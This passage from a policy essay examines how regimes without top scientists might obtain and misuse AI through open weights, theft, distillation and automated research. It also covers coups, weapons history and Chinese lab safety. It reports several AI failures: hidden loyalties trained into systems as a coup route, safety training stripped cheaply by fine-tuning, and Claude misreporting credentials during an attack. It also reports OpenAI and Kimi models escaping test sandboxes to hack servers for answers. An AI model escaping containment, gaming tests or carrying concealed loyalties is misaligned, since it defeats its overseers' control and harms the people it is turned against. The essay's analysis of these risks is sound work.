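Other measures give longer delays. On Epoch AI's own index, the average delay since January 2026 is four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. That suggests open models are somewhat worse than their published scores imply. For hacking, Barry reports a gap of 6–7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A regime that only downloads open models is therefore probably three to ten months behind the best public models. It is further behind whatever the leading companies have not released.

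Companies can't recall a model once they have published it, but they can stop publishing better ones. A regime that relies on downloaded models therefore depends on those companies' business decisions. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

To get the newest models, a regime would have to steal their weights. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Recent security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Another summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity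 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below level 3. The reviews describe how well the companies could resist an attack, so they don't show that any government has stolen weights.

A thief also needs chips, though perhaps not many. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Running thousands of copies takes far more chips. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. But a government that wants the model for breaking into power stations doesn't need to sell access to it.

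### What distillation saves

A company can distill a stronger model without breaking in, by buying access to it or getting access through resellers. Estimates of the compute saved vary widely with the test. Epoch AI looked at smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that developers had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Without distillation, developers would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match these models' scores on a test of PhD-level science, and at least a hundred times as much to match their scores on a mathematics test.

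Those figures probably overstate the benefits of distillation, because a small model can imitate a large one on a particular exam without being as good in general. Olmo 3, a model trained with distillation and other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Overall, it guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills.

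A distilled model gets worse as it shrinks. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a version distilled into a model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also can't supply everything a reasoning model needs, because such a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. A company that distils therefore still needs able engineers to build the exercises and run the training.

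In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using the method to extract billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, often through a grey market of resellers. The agencies call this the core of the companies' strategy and say it made development much faster and cheaper. They also say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

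The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 is hard to accept as written, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after V3 and R1. The agencies may mean later updates that kept the old names. Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds. The companies very probably distilled a lot, but DeepSeek also invented methods it could not have learned from copied text, so "core" may be too strong.

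The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect that a customer is distilling. If that works, it will work best against the least skilled copiers, who may end up with a worse model and not know why, whereas a good research team may notice the altered data.

### The falling price of a dangerous capability

A regime that can't afford today's best AI may only have to wait. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting a given test score from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one did as well for $0.0004 a question.

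Suppose a government wanted to ask one question of that difficulty about each of its citizens every day, such as whether their messages showed signs of disloyalty. For 26 million people, roughly the population of North Korea, that would have cost about $2.8 billion a year at the January 2025 price, nearly a tenth of the country's output. At the later price it would cost about $3.8 million.

The assumptions in this calculation favor the regime. It uses the prices American companies charge, and a government running models on smuggled chips would pay more. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented under the article that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may have paid for part of the fall in prices. Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. But even if the true cost were a hundred times the estimate,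 the surveillance would still cost less than the regime's hackers stole from Bybit in one day.

Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models but not of training them. A regime that copies someone else's model doesn't pay to train it.

### The know-how that doesn't copy

Sociologists who study weapons raise the serious objection that much of what weapon builders know is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily write down, so nobody can steal it in a document. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes this argument about nuclear weapons, drawing on interviews with American weapon designers. Computer programs could only approximate an explosion, and designers learned from experienced colleagues and from tests when to distrust the programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if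 a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, the world could partly lose the ability to make them.

They also pointed out that later programmes weren't much faster than the Manhattan Project, although it had already shown what worked. Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This part of the evidence is weaker because these countries also lacked plutonium. The Soviets tested their bomb within months of making enough of it, so plutonium production may have delayed them more than missing know-how did.

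The evidence from biology is better. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes how hard it was to move biological weapons work even within the Soviet programme. The plant that Ken Alibek ran in Kazakhstan took years to produce a usable anthrax weapon, even with written procedures and former staff from the military plant at Sverdlovsk. Living things behave differently in a new building, with different water and different people handling them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

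A regime that steals a trained AI model can use it without knowing why it works. Whatever the model's developers learned by practice, including things they couldn't explain, has already shaped the weights. Anyone who runs those weights with the same software on suitable chips gets practically the same behaviour.

Tacit knowledge still matters for running a model and building on it. An open-weight release comes with instructions and free software for running it, but stolen weights might not, and their developer may have written the software for chips the regime doesn't have. Chinese engineers already spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's chips. A thief might also have to rebuild the software that turns a model into a useful agent. But all of this is ordinary engineering that a few dozen competent people could probably do in months.

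The objection about tacit knowledge is much stronger against a regime that wants to improve a model it has stolen. Its engineers would know that a training run succeeded, but not which earlier attempts failed. A copied model also can't supply the manual skill needed to grow anthrax. It can only help teach that skill, and it is uncertain how much anyone can learn without a teacher in the room. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects better against a regime making biological weapons with AI advice than against one reading its citizens' messages or hacking a foreign bank, where the model can do most of the work on a computer.

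### AI that does the research

A regime that copies another country's work can never overtake that country unless its AI can do original research. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, although an agent's hour is hardly equivalent to a mathematician's.

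The agents may have had help with the main idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, first-rate mathematicians supplied the insight, and the result was closer to what Ord calls grind than it looks. Even so, a government that could buy that much grind in four days would need very few mathematicians.

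AI research is harder to automate than mathematics because its ideas are harder to check. A computer can verify a proof easily, but testing a new training method takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about four for one of its models. These are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues find their size hard to interpret. Still, companies are acting as if the help is real. For example, the share of OpenAI's research compute that ran coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

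#### Can progress feed itself?

Better AI does better research, which makes better AI. The economists ask whether this loop could speed up progress without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 0.065 points. To keep the loop going, that gain would have to raise research productivity enough to produce the next 1%, or by about 15% per point. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% per point, so each 1% improvement leads to only about 0.6% more. They add that the increase per point has been rising and could pass 15% soon.

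Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more detailed model and gets a less certain answer. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it gets out of each chip. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more of them. In 49% of his simulations, progress kept accelerating with no extra people or chips. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of those with the fastest.

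Tadepalli's formula can also show what a regime short of scientists would gain. However many chips it has, its research effort can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^2.56

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. (The exponent follows from his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another.) If AI can do half the tasks, 100 researchers can accomplish at most what about 590 would without AI. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 37,000.

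The table shows this regime's total research effort if it had enough chips to run AI that supplies as much labour as 1,000 researchers. Effort is measured in researchers working without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 100 people and AI labour worth 1,000 | Twice as many people | Ten times as much AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 730 | 550 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 1,200 | 6,800 |

When AI can do half the tasks, doubling the staff increases output more than using ten times as much AI labour does. When AI can do 90% of them, doubling the staff adds only about 9% to output, while using ten times as much AI labour raises it sixfold. Automation may therefore make a regime's scientists more valuable for a while and then make them matter very little.

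The last tasks left to humans may also be the ones that need exceptional people. Tadepalli objects to older models in which enough first-year computer science students could together match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But his own formula still treats all human researchers as equal. If the remaining 10% of the tasks require someone of Radford's ability, a regime with 100 ordinary engineers will fall far short of 6,800.

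A shortage of chips is harder to overcome. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips would have roughly a tenth as many automated researchers, if both ran equally good models. Epoch AI expects leading companies to use their AI to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the difference in chips stayed the same. Automated research therefore makes it easier for a regime with few scientists to build something dangerous, but possibly harder for it to catch up with the leaders.

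### Rulers who need fewer people

Besides scientists, rulers and would-be rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop them if enough refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without much human help. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, these people could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

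Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways that a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader might openly build AI systems that obey only the leader, and then replace human staff with them. Someone might secretly train a loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and activate it after governments had put those systems in charge of weapons and administration. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They think even established democracies could fall this way. Amodei similarly fears that AI could replace the people a tyrant needs to carry out orders.

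The argument applies equally to a dictator who already has power and wants a weapon. Biopreparat needed tens of thousands of staff, and one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, told the British about it. A programme in which AI agents did most of the thinking might need fifty people. Fewer people could then defect or refuse to work, and the regime would have fewer families to hold at home to make sure that staff returned from conferences.

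Full replacement is still some way off. A dictator who has replaced his analysts with AI still needs soldiers, guards and technicians, because machines can't yet do most of their work. But whether refusal works usually depends on how many people are involved, as the arithmetic of 30 scientists showed, so it might be enough for a ruler to replace the most reluctant tenth.

AI would also make the dictator depend on whoever installs the systems, maintains them and checks whom they obey. That person could secretly make the systems loyal to themselves, so the dictator would face the same risk of betrayal that Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's dictator faces from his vizier. A regime that runs a downloaded or stolen model knows even less about what is inside it, since no test reliably rules out hidden loyalties. First-rate researchers could at least look for them, so a cautious dictator might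 still want a few, though a reckless one would use the model without waiting for their checks.

### Models that refuse

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused, perhaps the AI could refuse instead. Leading companies already train their models to decline help with some kinds of harm, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want them to ensure that AI systems won't assist in coups. In some ways a model would be better at refusing than a person, because it has no salary to lose, no spouse in a guarded city, and no colleagues telling it that the job pays well. If a model reliably refuses, all 10,000 copies of it refuse, whereas a team of thirty scientists can carry on after one of them refuses.

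The same uniformity makes the protection fragile, because a request that gets past one copy gets past all of them. The request doesn't need to be clever. A government can ask for a summary of a million messages, then for a list of people who complain about food prices, and each task looks like customer research.

These refusals protect best when the regime has to use a model on a foreign company's computers, because the company can watch for abuse and close the account. They protect very little once the regime has the weights, because further training can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 each, using a single chip. Newer models are larger and cost more to retrain, but retraining them still costs far less than building them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to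 manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports the same general weakness in the models people can download today.

A regime that trains its own model doesn't have to remove another developer's safeguards, because it decides which answers to reward and can reward obedience from the start. The model might still pick up some scruples from the human writing it learns from. But the regime can test for them as often as it likes, correct whatever it finds, and start again from an earlier copy, which no government could do with a physicist. The model might hide some scruples, or the regime might miss them, more likely if its researchers are poor, but that would be a poor safeguard against catastrophic misuse.

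So the proposal to have AI refuse harmful orders is worth pursuing mainly in democracies, where it could stop an official or a company from misusing systems that others built and inspected. It would do much less to stop a government that already controls the laboratory.

### What the scientists are still worth

These substitutes weaken the case for worrying about brilliant scientists in particular, but they also extend the worry to regimes that have few of them. If a regime can wait three to ten months and then download the equivalent of what its own researchers would have built, then for most purposes those researchers save it only three to ten months. North Korea is a danger mainly because of the chips it can obtain, the models other people publish and the hackers it already has.

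A regime at the frontier is different, because it has nobody to copy. Its own scientists determine how soon it advances and what it discovers. If AI research then begins to accelerate itself, as it did in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, even a short lead might grow, and the leader might stop selling or publishing its best models. Followers would then lose access to the outputs they distil and the weights they download just when these mattered most. The worry about brilliant scientists is therefore strongest for a regime close to the frontier in the last few years before AI can do most of their work. China is the only country besides the United States now near that position, whatever one thinks of its government.

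Elsewhere, the scientists who matter most to a regime may never have worked for it. Moonshot's researchers made Kimi K3.1 Pro for paying customers, and anyone with enough chips can now run it. If they had all gone to work for American companies that keep their models closed, and every other Chinese laboratory had stopped publishing, the next best choice on 3 December for a regime with no researchers of its own might have been Amazon's Ergo. Hiring away all that talent would have set North Korea back by less than three months.

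## Whether such a regime would cause a catastrophe with AI

Stalin had atomic bombs for the last three and a half years of his life, and Mao had them for nearly twelve. Neither used one, although each killed millions of his own people by other means. So a ruler with no scruples may still not use a terrible weapon. Whether the same would hold for AI depends on the kind of harm, because spreading a disease and reading private messages carry very different risks for the government responsible.

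### Biological and chemical weapons

A state with a chemical industry can make poison gas without AI or exceptional chemists. Iraq produced mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s using decades-old chemistry and supplies from foreign companies. AI might help such a state find new compounds or fix production problems sooner, but the old compounds are deadly enough, and the state would still have to make and deliver tons of whichever it used.

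Knowledge matters more in biology, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. Amodei fears biological weapons more than any other destructive use of AI. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He was mainly concerned about people without the right training. A state that employs virologists would gain less, because its virologists already know much of what a model would tell an amateur.

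A state with laboratories but few good biologists could gain more from AI. The American government has judged that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. If so, a shortage of talent may be one thing holding the programme back, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise, though not the manual skill.

Exceptional scientists, or AI that could replace them, would matter most for organisms nobody has made yet. Amodei's example is "mirror life", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Existing organisms might be unable to digest it. Scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks AI far beyond today's might shorten that time. But a state that released such bacteria would kill its own people too. It might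 make them as a threat, and then the greatest danger would be an accidental release, like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

### Cyberattack

AI mainly lets a state that already has hackers attack many more targets at once. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. China's government said it opposed all cyberattacks.

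If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, they got this help from a model that American researchers had built. They needed people skilled enough to connect it to hacking tools and pass the attack off as legitimate security testing, but they didn't need anyone who could train a frontier model.

Hackers have also used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several unnamed cities this year, according to Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi. A long blackout in winter could kill many people, but Amodei thinks that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill than biological ones, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers. A cyberattack would probably do the most harm as part of a war, when the enemy could prevent repairs.

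### Conquest and blackmail

Amodei imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones directed by a powerful AI, and a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on strategy. If only one country had such AI, he writes, fighting it would be like a war between mice and humans. There is little direct evidence for anything so extreme. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but Amodei acknowledges that most drones there are not fully autonomous. A state would also need batteries, motors and factories to build its drones, however brilliant the design.

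Exceptional AI researchers matter more for conquest than for other kinds of misuse, because the opponent is also trying to improve. A better guidance system may help an army a great deal, but it helps very little once the enemy has it too. Blackmail also requires an advantage over the opponent, because the threatened country has to believe that it can't defend itself. A regime that downloads an open model gains no advantage over a rival that can also download it.

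A war could also start or spread by mistake. Qing Yuan warns that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict. Such a war wouldn't be deliberate misuse, though a regime that used these systems to threaten its neighbours would have created the danger.

### Repression at home

Secret police have long had more recordings than people to listen to them. Amodei thinks powerful AI could go through billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. China's government has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, and it exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Research has also found that police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest in Chinese cities. There is therefore better evidence for repression than for any other form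 of misuse by governments.

Amodei also fears that a chatbot could use years of knowledge about someone to talk them into almost any ideology. He points to people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using today's chatbots. This is weak evidence about whole populations, because a chatbot that can influence a lonely person who seeks it out may have much less effect on somebody who knows the police run it. Surveillance doesn't depend on persuading anyone, but brilliant scientists add least to it because it needs only an adequate model.

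### From having a weapon to using it

Three 20th-century regimes used chemical or biological weapons against some victims and largely held back against others.

| Regime | Weapon | Used against | Largely held back against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Poison gas | Prisoners in its camps | British and American forces |
| Imperial Japan | Gas and disease | China | The United States |
| Saddam Hussein's Iraq | Gas | Iran and Iraqi Kurds | The American-led coalition in 1991 |

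Each regime had much the same leaders and scientists in both cases, so the difference probably lay in the victims or the military situation.

Germany discovered nerve agents before anyone else and had made about 12,000 tons of one of them, tabun, by 1945. The Allies had nothing like it. When Hitler considered using it in 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, told him that the Allies could produce more gas than Germany and probably knew about nerve agents too, since some of the underlying chemistry had been published. Ambros was wrong about the nerve agents, but Allied bombers could have dropped older gases on German cities. Gas would also have disrupted the German army's transport, which relied heavily on horses.

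Hitler plainly had no general objection to gas, since his government murdered well over a million prisoners with it. People sometimes attribute his restraint in the war to a British gas attack that temporarily blinded him in 1918, but that experience doesn't explain why he used gas on prisoners and not on enemies who could gas Berlin in return.

Japan's biological warfare programme, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Japanese aircraft dropped fleas carrying plague on Chinese cities in 1940 and 1941, and troops spread cholera and typhoid during a campaign in 1942. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. The weapons also endangered the troops using them. A Japanese soldier whom the Americans later captured said that more than 1,700 on his own side died of disease in the 1942 campaign.

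China could not retaliate in kind when Japan used gas against it. President Roosevelt warned in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate if Japan continued, but Japan did continue and the United States did not retaliate. A threat made on another country's behalf is evidently harder to believe. When Japanese officers planned to spread disease on the American west coast in 1945, the army's chief of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu, vetoed the plan.

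Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983 to 1988 and killed thousands of soldiers. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. Iran had little ability to retaliate with gas, and other governments did very little to punish Iraq. Three years later Saddam still had chemical weapons, and bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents, but didn't use them against the American-led coalition. President Bush had threatened the "strongest possible response", and Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later told a UN inspector that Iraq took this to mean nuclear weapons.

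Fear of retaliation could explain all three cases, but so could military usefulness. Gas worked well against poorly equipped Iranian infantry attacking in large numbers, and would have worked much less well against fast-moving coalition troops with masks and protective suits. An enemy that can retaliate usually has good defences too, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. Racism may also explain part of the pattern, since the Nazis despised the Jews they murdered and many Japanese officers despised the Chinese.

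The same pattern appears outside dictatorships. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which could not retaliate in kind, but did not use them in the Korean War, by which time the Soviet Union had them too. The Soviet Union never used the germs that Biopreparat had prepared for war with the West. A regime's wickedness alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will attack another country with its worst weapons.

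### What a decisive advantage would change

AI could weaken the fear of retaliation if it enabled one country to disarm another. Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with far better AI. Such a country might use it to locate submarines, deceive or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. He also thinks an attacker might win through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that would clearly justify a nuclear response, or might send drones and bet that the other side would not start a nuclear war over them.

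But the attacker would have to be very confident. Suppose the target has ten nuclear-armed submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single survivor could devastate dozens of cities. Even at 99% for each submarine, the attack fails about one time in ten. The chances may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine may find them all, and then the attacker's odds are closer to 95%. No government could be sure of success without trying the attack, and a cautious dictator would probably not try.

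A reckless government might attack despite a 5% chance of failure, and so might a dictator whose advisers were afraid to mention that risk. A government that thinks its lead will last only a year might also attack, because waiting for better odds could mean losing the chance.

A regime may avoid weapons that have little military use, but this would restrain it less if AI made weapons more precise. Germs were a poor weapon for Japan partly because they infected Japanese soldiers. Amodei worries that advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries, although human populations overlap so much genetically that this may never work reliably. A conqueror would still have reason to avoid mass killing, since it would usually want the other country's factories and workers. With a large enough advantage, it could demand surrender instead of attacking. The most likely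 catastrophe from a decisive lead may therefore be lasting tyranny over more people, with fewer deaths than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests.

Most of these restraints don't apply to repression at home, even if the regime has no decisive advantage. A government that reads its citizens' messages doesn't have to fear retaliation from them, and it can use what it learns immediately. It can also start with terrorists or fraudsters and widen the search a little each year, so there may be no single point at which it decides to do something monstrous. Foreign governments sometimes impose sanctions, but they rarely go to war over how a nuclear-armed state treats its own people.

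If AI also reduces a ruler's need for people to carry out orders, a balance of power between countries won't make up for the loss of that check. Amodei points out that several states with equally good AI could each repress their own populations even if none could conquer the others. The only remaining limits would be the preferences of the ruler and the next ruler. Khrushchev, for example, eased Stalin's repression from the top, and no surveillance system would have stopped him.

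### Why ability and intent rarely meet, except in a state

Very few people both want to kill millions and know how. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the desire and the ability may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. AI could break this correlation by giving the loner the expert's ability.

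Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that one person in a million wants to kill on that scale and one in 100,000 could make a suitable weapon. If the desire and the ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both in a world of 8 billion would be 0.08, so there would most likely be nobody. If AI gave the ability to one person in 100, the expected number would be 80. A negative correlation between desire and ability would make the first figure lower, so the increase would be larger.

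Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's argument. He replies that if an attack requires great skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are less likely than others to try. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A senior member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but failed.

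Amodei gives more weight to the objection that people able to carry out a biological attack might still choose not to. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a particular enemy, and may take months of patient work. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as many people became capable of one. But he considers the risk serious across millions of people and several years, because only one of them needs a motive.

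A state can combine one person's intent to kill with another person's scientific ability, so it doesn't need anyone who has both. Gerhard Schrader, the IG Farben chemist who discovered tabun in 1936, was looking for insecticides. German law required inventors to report anything of possible military value, and the army developed tabun as a weapon. Each person in a weapons programme can have an ordinary reason for doing their part, as many of the people who worked for Biopreparat did.

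The rarity of murderous scientists therefore gives little protection against an evil regime. It may even help the regime, because disciplined people with careers to protect make good employees. Someone who works at a state laboratory can also carry out an attack independently. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an American army biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before a trial.

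States are easier to deter than lone attackers, however, because a ruler has a country to lose and enemies know where to retaliate. Neither is true of a suicidal attacker. Amodei therefore worries mainly about destruction by small groups and about conquest and tyranny by powerful states. Causing destruction may take little strength if the attack is hard to defend against, but seizing power requires overcoming everyone else.

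The filters that companies put on their models may stop an amateur, but not a government with its own model. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks help with biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. But an epidemic started by terrorists could reach any capital, and Amodei thinks dictatorships might agree to restrictions for this reason.

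### Caution in China's laboratories

Laboratories in an authoritarian state may still take danger seriously. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and exercises. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

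The removal doubled the model's failure rate on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By making the cuts, Moonshot gave up the selling point of a better hacking model than DeepSeek's.

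But the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, which solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot had also been less careful with K3. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking and that the model helped "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot also had a reason to improve its reputation, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

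American laboratories have also had serious accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for the answers. K3 also escaped from a test environment to find answers online, an incident that drew attention in August. These cases don't suggest that only dictatorships are careless.

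Observers disagree about how seriously Chinese developers take safety. In Graylin and colleagues' account of the July conference in Shanghai, Alvin Graylin found that leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that regulators cared mostly about politically sensitive content and paid comparatively little attention to chemical or biological misuse. Paul Triolo saw a growing network of institutes that test models and study extreme risks. Both can be right, because the institutes have little power over the companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable tester, also develops its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand to see a competitor's model before release.

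Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls make the problem worse because a company short of compute has less to spare for safety tests. They want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to make this argument, but safety tests do require chips.

The Qiushi essay of November 2026 goes further than earlier official writing. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. A few days after the essay appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI. US Treasury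 Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, though China's short account of the meeting gives little detail.

The essay may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slower development. A follow-up on Qiushi's website calls for red lines and human control, but also for room to experiment. Such warnings can also serve as propaganda. When the OpenAI models escaped in July, Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Getting Out of Control?* (2026), also on the Qiushi site, used the incident to argue that America's market-led approach neglects safety.

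The essay is also mostly about dangers that a government would want to avoid anyway. Its list includes deepfakes, criminal hacking, autonomous weapons and AI that escapes control, but not surveillance by governments. A ruler who fears losing control of AI has good reason to make it obedient, which is also what he needs to use it for repression. The essay is therefore decent evidence that influential people in China worry about an AI disaster, but almost no evidence of how the government would treat its own citizens.

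China's draft export controls have a similar limit. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find security flaws, which could protect people from criminals, but they wouldn't prevent the Chinese state from using the same technology. Moonshot's cuts protect people from whoever downloads K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot also trained the version that scored 90.5%, and a government that wanted a hacking model could ask for that version.

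## What happens when governments act on this fear

When a government fears that a rival's scientists will build a dangerous technology, it may build the technology itself, sooner than anyone otherwise would have. If the rival wasn't building it, the fear alone has brought the danger closer. This happened with the atomic bomb, and arguably with long-range missiles.

### The letter of 1939

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea from Germany. But in spring 1939, a French team published measurements showing that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain one. Szilard then turned to the American government, with help from his fellow Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. They asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter because President Roosevelt would know his name.

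Einstein's letter of 2 August offered only two pieces of evidence about Germany: it had halted uranium sales, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium (Einstein, 1939). The guess was right, since the German army had started a uranium project that spring, but a country expecting war could have kept its uranium for many other reasons. Szilard and Einstein didn't know how much uranium a bomb would need, and they thought the bomb might have to travel by ship. They also couldn't know that Germany would decide in 1942 against a crash programme.

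The letter led to a committee that achieved little for years, so it did not start the race by itself. The same fear drove the later push from Britain. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Frisch later explained that the idea of a bomb was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

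Fear of Germany drove both programmes, so Ord finds it surprising that the Allies spied so little on the German programme. They repeatedly sabotaged its heavy water but made no great effort to find out how far it had got until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

### The missile gap

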